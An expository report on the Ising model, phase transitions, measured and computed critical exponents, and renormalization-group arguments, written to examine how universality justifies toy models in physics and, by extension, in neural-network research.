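# Universality and renormalization as justification for toy models, in physics and in neural networks

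## The Ising model, phase transitions and the idea of a toy model

A toy model is a deliberately simplified system that researchers study in place of a more complicated one. Probably the best known in physics is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down. It began as a picture of a magnet. Physicists now also use it to calculate how real magnets and fluids behave close to a particular temperature, although a grid of arrows looks nothing like iron or carbon dioxide. Two ideas justify this use. Universality means that systems with different small-scale details have the same large-scale behaviour, and renormalization is a method for following how the description of a system changes as one looks at it more coarsely. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also work with toy models, and some of them have borrowed the physicists' terms. Whether the same justification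 applies to their models depends on what exactly it consists of, so this report begins with the physics.

### The Ising model

Take a regular lattice with N sites, for example a square grid in two dimensions or a cubic one in three. Each site i carries a variable sᵢ, the spin, which equals +1 (arrow up) or −1 (arrow down). A configuration is a complete assignment of ups and downs, and its energy is

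E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of nearest neighbours and J is a positive constant, the strength of the interaction. Two neighbours that agree contribute −J and two that disagree contribute +J, so agreement lowers the energy. Suppose every spin on a square grid points up. Turning one of them over spoils four agreeing pairs and raises the energy by 8J. An external magnetic field B adds a second term, −B Σ sᵢ, which favours spins that point along the field.

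At temperature T (in units of energy), each configuration occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The grid with one overturned spin is therefore e^(−8J/T) times as probable as the fully aligned grid, a factor of about 0.0003 when T equals J and about 0.37 when T equals 8J. High-energy configurations hardly ever occur at low temperatures. As the temperature rises, energy matters less, and the outcome depends more on how many configurations produce it. For example, 100 spins can all point up in exactly one way, but they can split into fifty up and fifty down in about 10²⁹ ways. Tong's Cambridge lecture notes, *Statistical Field Theory* (2017), describe the model's physics as a contest between energy, which favours order, and entropy, which measures the number of configurations and favours disorder.

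The magnetization m is the sum of all the spins divided by N, averaged over configurations with the probabilities above. It is 1 when all the spins are up, −1 when they are all down, and 0 when ups and downs balance.

### Phase transitions and the critical point

A phase is a state of matter with its own qualitative properties, such as ice, water or steam, and a phase transition is an abrupt change from one phase to another. The Ising model has two kinds of phase transition on a grid of two or more dimensions. In the first, the temperature stays low while the magnetic field changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, and the magnetization jumps from a negative value to a positive value of the same size. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Boiling is another example, since the density drops suddenly when liquid turns to vapour.

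When the sweep is repeated at higher temperatures, the jump gets smaller, and it disappears at a temperature called T_c. This is the critical point, where two phases become indistinguishable and fluctuations occur at all sizes. Water also has a critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Above that temperature, thin vapour can be compressed until it is as dense as a liquid without condensing. When a magnet is cooled through T_c with the field at zero, its magnetization grows smoothly from zero, which physicists call a continuous transition.

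An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For a magnet it is the magnetization, and for a fluid it is the difference in density between liquid and vapour, which falls to zero at the critical point because the two phases become identical there.

An Ising model with finitely many spins cannot have a sharp phase transition, as Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. Every thermodynamic property of the model follows from the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations. With finitely many spins, this is a finite sum of smooth functions, so no property can change abruptly. In zero field, reversing every spin also leaves the energy unchanged, so the average magnetization of any finite grid is exactly zero at every temperature. Physicists therefore take limits in a fixed order. They apply a weak field, let the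 number of spins go to infinity, and only then reduce the field to zero. The magnetization that remains is the spontaneous magnetization. A real sample has something like 10²³ atoms, and its properties change so steeply at T_c that the change is indistinguishable from a true jump. Still, Kadanoff concludes that sharply distinct phases are partly a product of the theorist's extrapolation. Treating a sample as infinite is already an idealization, even before its atoms are replaced with spins.

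### Correlation length and critical exponents

Each spin in the model interacts only with its neighbours, but it affects more distant spins indirectly because those neighbours interact with their own. If one spin is fixed pointing up, the spins around it will point up a little more often. Away from the critical point, this effect decays with distance r roughly as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations in one place affect another. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of emergent phenomena across the sciences, contrasts the correlation length with the lattice spacing and the size of the whole grid. The modeller chooses the spacing and the grid size, whereas the correlation length results from the interactions and varies with temperature.

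As the temperature approaches T_c, the correlation length grows without limit. Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* describes the grid at T_c as containing aligned "islands" of every size. If fluctuations stretch over thousands of lattice spacings, the details within one spacing may have little effect on them. Renormalization is needed to turn this intuition into an argument.

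Critical exponents put numbers on the approach to the critical point. Let t = (T_c − T)/T_c be the fractional distance from the critical temperature, so that t is 0.01 for a magnet one per cent below T_c. Just below T_c the magnetization follows a power law:

m ∝ t^β

The power β is a critical exponent. When a magnet's temperature gets a hundred times closer to T_c, its magnetization falls by a factor of 10 if β is 1/2, but only by a factor of about 4.6 if β is 1/3. Other quantities have their own exponents, and each has a counterpart in a fluid.

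| Magnet | Fluid | Power law near the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetization | Density difference between liquid and vapour | t^β |
| Susceptibility (response of the magnetization to a weak field) | Compressibility (response of the volume to pressure) | t^(−γ) |
| Heat capacity | Heat capacity | t^(−α) |
| Correlation length | Correlation length | t^(−ν) |
| Magnetization at T_c in a field B | Density change at T_c when the pressure differs from its critical value by B | B^(1/δ) |

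(Where a quantity also exists above T_c, the law uses the size of t without its sign.)

Part of this independence from detail is easy to prove: β cannot depend on J, because in zero field J and T enter the probabilities only through the ratio J/T. Doubling J therefore doubles T_c and leaves the magnetization unchanged as a function of t. Predicting iron's critical temperature from the model requires a value of J for iron, but the exponents contain no constant that a modeller could adjust to fit the data, which makes them an unusually strict test. This argument covers only J, and does not explain why β should stay the same if triangular cells replace square ones or forces between second neighbours are added, let alone if molecules replace the arrows.

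### What the model leaves out

The Ising model leaves out much of the physics of a real ferromagnet. The magnetism comes from electrons, and calculating the material's properties requires the band theory of solids, a quantum-mechanical account of how electrons move through a crystal. Kadanoff calls the Ising model a shortcut past that work. Its spins are classical, so each is either up or down, never in a superposition of the two. Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, points to the rival Heisenberg model, which uses the quantum spins of electrons instead of plus and minus signs. In many materials, the magnetic moments of atoms can point in many directions, so two-valued spins suit only magnets whose crystals have a single favoured axis. The model also omits forces between more distant atoms, as well as the crystal's vibrations, impurities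 and defects. Its energy formula determines only how often each configuration occurs once the system has settled down, not how spins change over time.

The Ising model looks like an even worse fit for a fluid. To apply it to one, physicists treat an up spin as a site that holds a particle and a down spin as an empty site, so sᵢ = 2nᵢ − 1, where nᵢ is 1 or 0. The energy then becomes that of a "lattice gas", in which no two particles share a site and particles on neighbouring sites attract each other. The magnetic field becomes the chemical potential, which controls how many particles there are. This translation is exact, but the lattice gas is a strange sort of fluid. Real molecules are not confined to a lattice and can be any distance apart. They have shapes and velocities, and the forces between two water molecules differ from those between two argon atoms. Tong, who sets out the translation,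 concedes that there is no prior reason to expect the Ising model to describe a gas particularly well.

### Toy models, minimal models and the puzzle

Toy models are usually used to answer qualitative questions, and if that were their only use, none of this would matter. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines them as "highly idealized and extremely simple models", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* adds that they usually predict poorly. McKenzie sees their main use as finding out what is possible. A claim about possibility needs only one example, so one grid of arrows that becomes ordered through forces between neighbours is enough to show that such forces alone can produce order across a whole sample, however unlike iron the grid may be.

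It is not obvious why a fluid near its critical point should have the same critical exponent β as the Ising model, which leaves out so much about the fluid. Here it helps to define a minimal model, which is a toy model that keeps only the features on which a chosen behaviour depends. The Ising model could be minimal for a fluid's critical exponents and still be no help with its boiling point or viscosity. While "toy" only describes how a model was built, calling it minimal also implies that the features it omits do not affect the chosen behaviour in the target, and that claim needs evidence.

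The most natural justification for a toy model is that it shares the important features of its target. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* (Rice, 2020) describes the standard view among philosophers of science, which is that an idealized model may explain something if it accurately represents the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that do not. A model of the solar system can treat planets as perfect spheres and ignore what they are made of, because their orbits depend very little on either. But this requires already knowing which factors make a difference, and resemblance alone does not reveal that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ship's hull at a scale of 1:100. The small hull has exactly the right shape, but engineers cannot multiply its water resistance by 100 to get the ship's resistance. The relation between the two is nonlinear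 and complicated, and establishing it takes a separate study.

The other kind of support is a proof that the differences between model and target, however large, do not affect the behaviour in question. For example, the totals of many independent die throws and of many coin tosses follow nearly the same bell-shaped curve, once we adjust for its centre and width. The central limit theorem explains why and states the conditions under which this holds. The counterpart in physics is the universality class, a set of systems that share one large-scale limit and hence one set of critical exponents. If the arrows and the fluid belong to the same class, the exponents found for the arrows also apply to the fluid.

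Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such models explain through this second kind of account, and not through any features they share with real systems. Other philosophers doubt that an explanation can do without shared features altogether. A model can have both kinds of support, and Rice grants that a model in the same class as its target will often also get the important causes right.

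Rice also separates the fact that two systems belong to one class from the explanation of why they do, and thinks the fact alone can justify using the model. That seems right, but matching measurements only support using the model for systems that people have already measured. A proof is more useful to someone studying a new system, because it also covers systems that nobody has measured yet and shows when the model stops being reliable.

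### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them. Width is the number of units in a layer. Its role in theory is somewhat like that of the number of spins in a magnet, because the mathematics often becomes simpler as either number goes to infinity. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. For a language model, it is low when the network gives high probability to the words that come next in a text. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss.

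Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Researchers often experiment on a small network, or one with a deliberately planted flaw, hoping to learn about much larger systems. Like physicists who use toy models, they need a reason to expect that what they learn from the simple system will apply to the real one.

In physics, the evidence on that puzzle includes measured exponents, the theory of renormalization, cases where universality fails, and philosophical analysis of what a minimal model explains. For neural networks, the evidence includes theorems about very wide networks, loss curves from networks of different sizes, comparisons of what separately trained networks learn, and experiments that test whether alignment findings in one model hold in smaller or larger ones.

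## Measurement: critical exponents of fluids, magnets and the Ising model

For most of the Ising model's first forty years, physicists did not expect it to predict measurements on any real material. They changed their minds in the 1960s, mainly because of experiments on ordinary gases. Niss (2005), in *Phenomena, Models and Understanding*, traces this change through the papers of the time and finds that the model's agreement with experiment convinced physicists before anyone could explain why it agreed.

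### From Ising's chain to Onsager's solution

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920 and gave it to his student Ernst Ising, whose 1925 paper solved it for a single line of spins. Such a chain has no phase transition. If all the spins point up, flipping every spin to the right of some point leaves only one pair of neighbours pointing in opposite directions. This raises the energy by 2J however long the chain is, and a long chain has many places where such a break can occur. Breaks therefore occur all along it at any temperature above zero, about one every eight spins when T = J and one every 3,000 when T = J/4, and the up and down stretches cancel out. Ising wrongly concluded that a three-dimensional block would not become magnetic either.

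On a two-dimensional grid, a boundary encloses each island of reversed spins and adds 2J of energy for every pair of neighbours it separates. With each extra step in the boundary's length, the number of possible shapes grows at most threefold, while the probability of each shape is multiplied by e^(−2J/T). At low enough temperatures, large islands are therefore very rare and most spins keep pointing the same way. Rudolf Peierls published an argument of this kind in 1936. De Oliveira (2025) points out in *Origins of the Ising model* that the result extends to three dimensions.

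By then physicists had a quantum theory of magnetism and had dropped the Ising model as a description of real magnets. They came back to it for mathematical reasons. Existing theories of phase transitions depended on approximations, and it was hard to tell which of their predictions came from the physics and which from the approximation. The best known was mean-field theory, in which each part responds to the average of all the others. For the Ising model in zero field it gives

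m = tanh(T_c m/T)

When m is small, tanh x is close to x − x³/3, so the equation gives m ≈ √(3t) just below T_c. Mean-field theory therefore predicts β = 1/2 for every lattice in any number of dimensions. Van der Waals's nineteenth-century equation for fluids also gives 1/2.

In 1941 Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier studied the Ising model because it was simple enough to treat without such approximations. They showed that if the square grid has a single transition, it must occur where sinh(2J/T) = 1, at a temperature of about 2.27J, compared with 4J in mean-field theory. Lars Onsager then solved the square grid exactly for zero field and published the solution in 1944. He found that the heat capacity grows without limit as T approaches T_c, in proportion to −ln|T − T_c|, whereas the best approximation of the time had predicted a finite jump. In 1952 C. N. Yang published a derivation of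 the magnetization exponent, β = 1/8.

Onsager did not compare the result with any experiment, and Wannier suspected that the logarithm was peculiar to two dimensions. Many physicists regarded the solution as a mathematical curiosity. Yang later recalled hearing people talk about "contracting the Ising disease".

### Fluids and magnets in the 1960s

One important measurement was already in print. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim collected published densities for eight fluids: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. Guggenheim divided each temperature and density by its value at the critical point, and the data fell close to a single curve. Niss (2011), in *History of the Lenz–Ising model 1965–1971*, gives the formula that Guggenheim fitted:

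(ρ_L − ρ_G)/ρ_c = (7/2) t^(1/3)

Here ρ_L and ρ_G are the densities of liquid and vapour, and ρ_c is the density at the critical point. At t = 0.001, the two densities differ by 35 per cent of ρ_c. Guggenheim at first claimed this fit only for argon, and extended the claim to the other gases in 1950.

The shared curve is weaker evidence for universality than it looks. Small, simple molecules attract and repel one another in similar ways, so their curves might well coincide once the units are adjusted, as van der Waals's equation already predicts. The exponent is stronger evidence, because van der Waals's equation predicts 1/2 and the measured value was 1/3.

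Physicists had no exact solution of the Ising model in three dimensions, so they had to estimate its exponents to compare it with fluids. Cyril Domb's group in London and others did this using long series expansions. In 1964 Michael Fisher, who worked with Domb, compared these estimates with the best data on fluids. For the density difference, Fisher used measurements of xenon by Weinberger and Schneider in Ottawa. Xenon is convenient because it consists of single atoms and its critical point is near room temperature. The heat capacity data were new measurements of argon by Alexander Voronel's group in Moscow, taken to within one part in 10,000 of T_c. The exponent δ, which relates pressure to density at T_c, came from earlier data on xenon, carbon dioxide and hydrogen.

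| Exponent | Fluids, measured, about 1964 | 3D Ising model, estimated, about 1964 | 3D Ising model, current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.345 ± 0.015 | 0.303 to 0.318 | 0.326 |
| α (above T_c) | below 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.110 |
| δ | 4.2 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 4.79 |

Fisher called the agreement in β "remarkable, and perhaps unexpected", but thought the remaining gap was real and probably arose because the model confines molecules to lattice sites. With two colleagues, Fisher attributed the gap in δ to the same kind of artificiality. The last column counts against both explanations. In every row, the model's current value lies between the two figures from the 1960s, so both the measurements and the old estimates for the model were off. It was therefore a mistake to blame these small gaps on details missing from the toy model.

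The evidence from magnets was more mixed. In manganese fluoride (MnF₂), neighbouring manganese spins point in opposite directions along a single favoured axis, and the order parameter is the magnetization of one of the two interlocking sets of spins. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured it from the frequency at which the fluorine nuclei absorb radio waves, and found an exponent close to 1/3. Beta-brass, an alloy of copper and zinc, is another natural candidate for Ising behaviour, since each lattice site holds one of two kinds of atom, which alternate regularly below T_c. Jens Als-Nielsen and Ove Dietrich scattered neutrons from beta-brass and obtained ν = 0.647 ± 0.002, and Fisher and Burford calculated 0.643 ± 0.003 for the Ising model in 1967. The two results agree within their errors, but the current value for the model is 0.630, well below both.

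The measured susceptibility exponent γ of common ferromagnets was about 1.35, compared with 1.25 for the three-dimensional Ising model. Benedek concluded in 1966 that the Ising model was generally inadequate for real ferromagnets and that the Heisenberg model, whose spins can point in any direction, did much better.

Still, the results for gases were enough to change the Ising model's reputation. Looking back in 1995, Yang also credited universality and scaling. Niss disagrees, arguing that no one in the mid-1960s used universality to defend the model, and that the model was used to support the scaling hypothesis rather than the reverse. On this account, physicists trusted the model for several years only because its numbers matched the measurements.

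### Current values

Physicists now have two very precise ways to compute the exponents. Monte Carlo simulation flips spins at random on a computer, with the right probabilities, and gets the exponents by comparing grids of different sizes. The conformal bootstrap instead starts from the symmetries of a system at its critical point and requires the system's correlations to be consistent with one another, which rules out nearly every combination of exponents.

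*Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) used this second method to obtain ν = 0.62997097(12) for the three-dimensional Ising model, where the digits in brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits. The best Monte Carlo value it lists is 0.62998(5). It also reports η = 0.036297612(48). Exactly at T_c, correlations in three dimensions fall off with distance r as 1/r^(1+η).

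The other exponents follow from these two through the scaling relations, which in three dimensions include

β = ν(1 + η)/2

γ = ν(2 − η)

α = 2 − 3ν

These give β = 0.3264, γ = 1.2371 and α = 0.1101. The three values satisfy α + 2β + γ = 2, a relation that John Essam and Fisher proposed in 1963.

| System | β | γ | ν | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 (finite jump) |
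| Ising model, two dimensions (exact) | 1/8 | 7/4 | 1 | 0 (logarithm) |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.3264 | 1.2371 | 0.62997 | 0.1101 |
| Fluids | about 0.33 | above 1.1 (xenon) | – | below 0.1 (argon, above T_c) |
| Binary liquid mixtures | about 1/3 | – | – | – |
| Uniaxial magnets | about 0.33 | – | – | – |
| Binary alloys | about 0.33 | – | 0.647 ± 0.002 (beta-brass) | – |

A binary mixture is a pair of liquids that separate below a critical temperature, and its order parameter is the difference in composition between the two layers. Fisher's example was carbon tetrachloride with a fluorocarbon. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives the value of about 0.33 for fluids, uniaxial magnets and alloys. The more specific measurements in the table date from the 1960s. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025), a review of the method, reports that the computed exponents of the three-dimensional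 model also agree with laboratory measurements.

An example shows how far apart the theories are. Let t = 0.0001, which for water means about 0.06 °C below the critical temperature. The order parameter is then proportional to

- 0.0001^(1/2) = 0.01 in mean-field theory,
- 0.0001^0.3264 ≈ 0.05 in the three-dimensional Ising model,
- 0.0001^(1/8) ≈ 0.32 in the two-dimensional Ising model.

The constant of proportionality differs between materials, so experimenters estimate β from how quickly the order parameter shrinks over a range of temperatures.

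Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two-dimensional and three-dimensional Ising models. Quanta Magazine reports that measurements of argon and helium confirmed the critical exponents in Onsager's solution, and mentions 1/8 and 7/4 as examples of such exponents. Those values are for a two-dimensional grid, but a bulk fluid is three-dimensional. Using β = 1/8 for a bulk fluid would make its predicted order parameter at t = 0.0001 roughly six times too large. The heat capacity did resemble Onsager's result, since it seemed to rise logarithmically in argon, oxygen and helium. For argon and oxygen this was an approximation, because a power law with an exponent as small as 0.11 looks much like a logarithm over a limited range of temperatures. From t = 0.01 to t = 0.0001, t^(−0.11) grows by a factor of only about 1.7.

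### The helium experiment

Helium was the first substance reported to show such a match. At about 2.2 K, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without viscosity. Michael Buckingham and William Fairbank noted in 1961 that its heat capacity has the same kind of singularity at this transition as in Onsager's solution. The resemblance was largely a coincidence. The order parameter of superfluid helium has two components, like an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane, whereas the Ising model's has one. Helium therefore belongs to a different universality class, the three-dimensional XY class. Its α is slightly below zero, so the heat capacity has a sharp but finite peak, which the early measurements could not distinguish from a logarithmic divergence.

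Helium later provided the most precise experimental test of a critical exponent. Gravity is the main obstacle to such measurements on Earth. The liquid at the bottom of a container is under more pressure than the liquid at the top, and the transition temperature depends on pressure, so gravity smears the transition over about 1.3 millionths of a degree per centimetre of depth. A very shallow sample would reduce the smearing, but near the transition the correlation length becomes so large that a thin layer no longer behaves like bulk liquid.

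A team led by John Lipa at Stanford therefore sent the experiment into orbit on the Space Shuttle in October 1992. *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity* (Lipa, Nissen and colleagues, 2003) describes the apparatus, a spherical copper vessel of helium with thermometers that could resolve less than a billionth of a degree. The team applied small pulses of heat and measured how much the temperature rose. They came within two billionths of a degree of the transition, or t of about 10⁻⁹, and saw no smearing. Their final value was α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003.

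Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, simulated lattice models in helium's universality class and obtained 1/ν = 1.48872(5), so ν is about 0.6717 and, by the relation α = 2 − 3ν, α is about −0.0152. The measured value differs from this by about eight times its stated error. Other calculations agree with Hasenbusch's result. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) lists the shuttle result, ν = 0.6709(1), alongside an earlier Monte Carlo value of 0.67169(7) and a bootstrap value of 0.671754(99).

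The measured and calculated values used to agree well. The team's first analysis gave α = −0.0106 ± 0.0004, and *Theory and Satellite Experiment for Critical Exponent alpha of lambda-Transition* (1999) calculated −0.0113 ± 0.0010. Both values have since changed. The team's reanalysis shifted α by more than five times the original error, nearly as much as the current gap between measurement and calculation.

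Given this history, an undetected error in the experiment or its analysis is the more likely explanation, especially since simulation and the bootstrap agree so closely despite being such different methods. Hasenbusch sees little room for doubt about the theoretical value and calls for a reanalysis or a new experiment. But nobody has identified such an error. Lipa and colleagues estimated the bias from residual gravity, the surface of the sample and a neglected term in the fitted formula, and each was below 0.0001. Independent measurements of helium's superfluid density gave an exponent of 0.6705 ± 0.0006, which should equal ν. This is closer to the shuttle's value than to the theoretical one, but not precise enough to decide between them.

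New data have not resolved the disagreement either. *Universal scaling of fluctuations and correlations across the superfluid transition* (2026) reports ν = 0.65(8), which is consistent with the XY class, but the uncertainty is about a hundred times as large as the disagreement. The disagreement is tiny compared with the differences between classes. Helium has α = −0.0127, so it is clearly not in the Ising class, where α is +0.110. However, systems in one class should have exactly the same exponents, so if the disagreement turned out to be real, physicists would have to revise either the theory or helium's classification.

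### What matching exponents show

Matching critical exponents can place a fluid in the Ising class, but they do not explain why such different systems form a class. Rice also draws this distinction. Rodriguez describes a class established by matching exponents as a generalization from experience.

Matching exponents are also weaker evidence for that generalization than the size of the tables suggests. The scaling relations leave only two independent exponents, so a fluid that obeys them and matches the model in β and γ must also match it in α, δ and ν. Exponents also differ little between classes. In helium's class β is about 0.349, compared with 0.326 in the Ising class, and Fisher's xenon value of 0.345 ± 0.015 is nearer to helium's, although xenon belongs to the Ising class. In the 1960s, Fisher could list a fluid, a binary mixture and the ferromagnet europium sulphide as all having β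 near 1/3, partly because the measurements were too coarse to tell the classes apart.

Changing one detail of a model at a time gives better evidence. In 1960 D. M. Burley plotted the magnetization of the Ising model for several lattices. According to Niss, the curves fell into two groups, one for two dimensions and one for three, with only small differences within each group. Leo Kadanoff's group noted in 1967 that γ was 1.25 on all three common cubic lattices. Fisher concluded from results like these that, near the critical point, dimension matters a great deal and the details of the forces matter relatively little.

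Changing the lattice is a mild test, though, because a real fluid has no lattice. Fisher also used the exact translation between the Ising magnet and the lattice gas to explain why real magnets and gases have similar exponents, but this explanation works only if the model is already realistic enough in the respects that matter.

In 1970 Robert Griffiths and Kadanoff independently proposed that critical phenomena fall into classes whose members share the same critical behaviour. This universality hypothesis organized the measurements well, and it accounted for the Ising model's failure on common ferromagnets by placing them in a separate class. But it was a generalization from known cases, and physicists could not derive the classes until Kenneth Wilson developed the renormalization group in 1971.

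## Theory: how renormalization shows which details do not matter

The renormalization group replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, rescales the result to make it comparable with the original, and repeats both steps many times. If two models become more alike with every repetition, their differences cannot affect what happens at large scales. Mathematicians can carry out this argument in full for a simple case in probability theory.

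### The central limit theorem

The sum of n independent random numbers drawn from one distribution with mean zero and variance σ² has variance nσ², so dividing the sum by √n brings the variance back to σ². By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this rescaled sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, whatever shape the original distribution had.

Skewness and excess kurtosis show how quickly the original shape disappears. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how much heavier its tails are than a Gaussian's. Both are zero for a Gaussian. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the variance to the power 3/2, and excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the variance squared. Cumulants of independent numbers add up, so summing n numbers from the same distribution multiplies the variance and both of these cumulants by n. Skewness therefore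 shrinks as n/n^(3/2) = n^(−1/2), and excess kurtosis as n/n² = 1/n. For example, the waiting times between radioactive decays have a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. For the sum of 100 waiting times these fall to 0.2 and 0.06, and for the sum of 10,000 to 0.02 and 0.0006.

*Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* and *Analogies in theoretical physics* (2010) derive the central limit theorem by repeated doubling. Each round adds the random numbers in pairs and divides each sum by √2, which turns one probability distribution into another. The next round does the same with the results. The Gaussian is a fixed point because the sum of two independent Gaussian numbers, divided by √2, has the same distribution as either of them.

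*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) breaks a distribution's small deviation from a Gaussian into basic shapes, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each round multiplies shape k by 2^(1−k/2) without changing its form. All the shapes with k above 2 shrink, including skewness (k = 3, a factor of 0.71) and excess kurtosis (k = 4, a factor of 0.5). The first three do not shrink, but they change only the total probability, the mean and the variance, which the theorem fixes in advance. If the mean is slightly off zero, the error grows by a factor of √2 per round. Predicting the distribution of a large sum therefore requires only the mean and variance of the original numbers.

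The theorem also has conditions. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) divides the sum of each pair by an arbitrary number a instead of √2. If the variance is finite, only a = √2 gives a limit of finite, nonzero width. Larger values shrink the distribution towards a single point. The Cauchy distribution has infinite variance because its tails fall off only as 1/x², and the average of two Cauchy numbers has exactly the same distribution as one of them. It is thus a fixed point for a = 2, and averaging a million such numbers gives no better estimate of the centre than a single one.

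The spins in a magnet violate a different condition, independence. Above T_c, spins much further apart than the correlation length are nearly independent, so the totals of large enough blocks still add up to a Gaussian. At T_c the correlation length is infinite, so no block is large enough. On a square grid, correlations at T_c fall off with distance only as r^(−1/4). Adding them up over all pairs of spins shows that the total of N spins is typically of order N^(15/16), compared with N^(1/2) for independent spins. For a million spins, that is roughly 400,000 instead of 1,000.

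Such totals need a different rescaling, and their limit may have a different shape. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) works this out for a hierarchical model, in which spins interact in pairs, pairs interact with pairs, and so on. The limit at the critical point is Gaussian or non-Gaussian depending on how quickly the interaction weakens with distance. For the two-dimensional Ising class, *Hidden universality of rare fluctuations and a central-limit structure at criticality* (2026) compares simulations of four models at their critical points. After normalization, the order parameter had the same distribution in all four, even for fluctuations with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰. This numerical evidence suggests, but does not prove, that strongly dependent spins also have a limit law that many models share.

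### Kadanoff's blocks and Wilson's flow

In 1966 Kadanoff applied a similar procedure to the Ising model. It divides the grid into square blocks of b × b spins and replaces each block with a single spin, for example by majority vote. It then shrinks the picture by a factor of b, so that the block spins sit on a grid like the original. Kadanoff assumed that the block spins also behave like an Ising model, but with a different interaction strength. In zero field, each step therefore changes the ratio K = J/T into a new value K'.

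The physical distance over which fluctuations are felt is still the same, but the lattice spacing is now b times as large. Measured in lattice spacings, the correlation length has therefore shrunk:

ξ(K') = ξ(K)/b

Repeated renormalization steps eventually shrink any finite correlation length below one lattice spacing. A model at its critical point has an infinite correlation length, which stays infinite, so the model remains critical after every step. Duminil-Copin explains that if critical Ising models on different lattices all approach the same fixed point, they must have the same critical exponents.

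Kadanoff's assumption is not quite right, because block spins usually also interact with their second neighbours, in groups of four, and in more complicated ways. Wilson's method tracks all these interactions. It treats a model as a point in a space with one axis for every possible kind of coupling, and each step moves the point. To find the new couplings, one adds up the probabilities of all the detailed configurations that produce each arrangement of block spins, then looks for the energy formula that would give these totals. *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations* (Arz, 2026) describes the resulting path as a flow that filters out short-range details.

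### One dimension

For a chain of spins, a short calculation gives the new coupling exactly. The simplest way to coarse-grain a chain is decimation, which removes every second spin. Let s₂ be a spin between s₁ and s₃. The probability of a configuration contains the factor e^(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)), and adding up the two cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives

- 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree,
- 2 if they disagree.

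A direct coupling K' between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement e^(2K') times as probable as disagreement. The two descriptions therefore match if e^(2K') = cosh 2K, or

K' = ½ ln cosh 2K

Starting from K = 1, where the temperature equals J, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in successive steps. The correlation length, which starts at 3.7 spacings, halves with each step, as expected. A much colder chain takes more steps. From K = 10, each step at first reduces the coupling by about 0.35, and almost nothing is left after about thirty steps. The only fixed points are K = 0, where the spins are independent, and K = ∞, where they all align. Every finite K flows to zero, so at any temperature above zero the chain looks disordered at large enough scales. This is Ising's 1925 result, and the derivation is exact.

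### Two dimensions

On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours. Removing one spin leaves a factor that depends on the sum of those four, whose absolute value is 4, 2 or 0. These three cases have different weights, which a coupling between nearest neighbours alone cannot reproduce. Removing spins therefore also creates couplings along diagonals and among four spins, and the next step creates still more. A formula for K alone requires an approximation.

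Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a simple way to do this. Before removing any spins, they removed some of the bonds and doubled the strength of the ones they kept. *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations* (2024) describes it as bundling two bonds of the original lattice together. The spins to be removed then have only two neighbours each, as in a chain, and the one-dimensional formula applies with 2K in place of K:

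K' = ½ ln cosh 4K

The extra factor of 2 changes the outcome completely.

| Steps | One dimension, from K = 1 | Two dimensions, from K = 0.25 | Two dimensions, from K = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

A third fixed point lies between the last two starting points, at K ≈ 0.305. A coupling that starts below it shrinks and the grid looks more and more disordered, while one that starts above it grows and the grid looks more and more ordered. This makes the fixed point unstable, and it marks the phase transition.

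The formula also gives a critical exponent. Near the fixed point, one step multiplies the deviation of K from its fixed-point value by the slope of the formula, 2 tanh 4K, which is about 1.68 there. The same step halves the correlation length. If the correlation length varies as the deviation to the power −ν, then 1.68^ν = 2, so ν = ln 2 / ln 1.68 ≈ 1.34.

The exact values are 0.441 for the critical coupling and 1 for ν. The approximation puts the transition temperature at 3.28J instead of 2.27J. It correctly finds a transition in two dimensions and none in one, and shows how the exponent comes from the slope at an unstable fixed point, but its numerical values are inaccurate. *Critical properties of Ising model on Sierpinski fractals*, which extends the approximation to dimensions between one and two, notes that the method is exact in one dimension but predicts poorly in higher ones. Just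 above one dimension, the extension gives a critical temperature of about 2(D − 1)J, where D is the dimension, so the transition temperature drops smoothly to zero as the grid becomes a chain.

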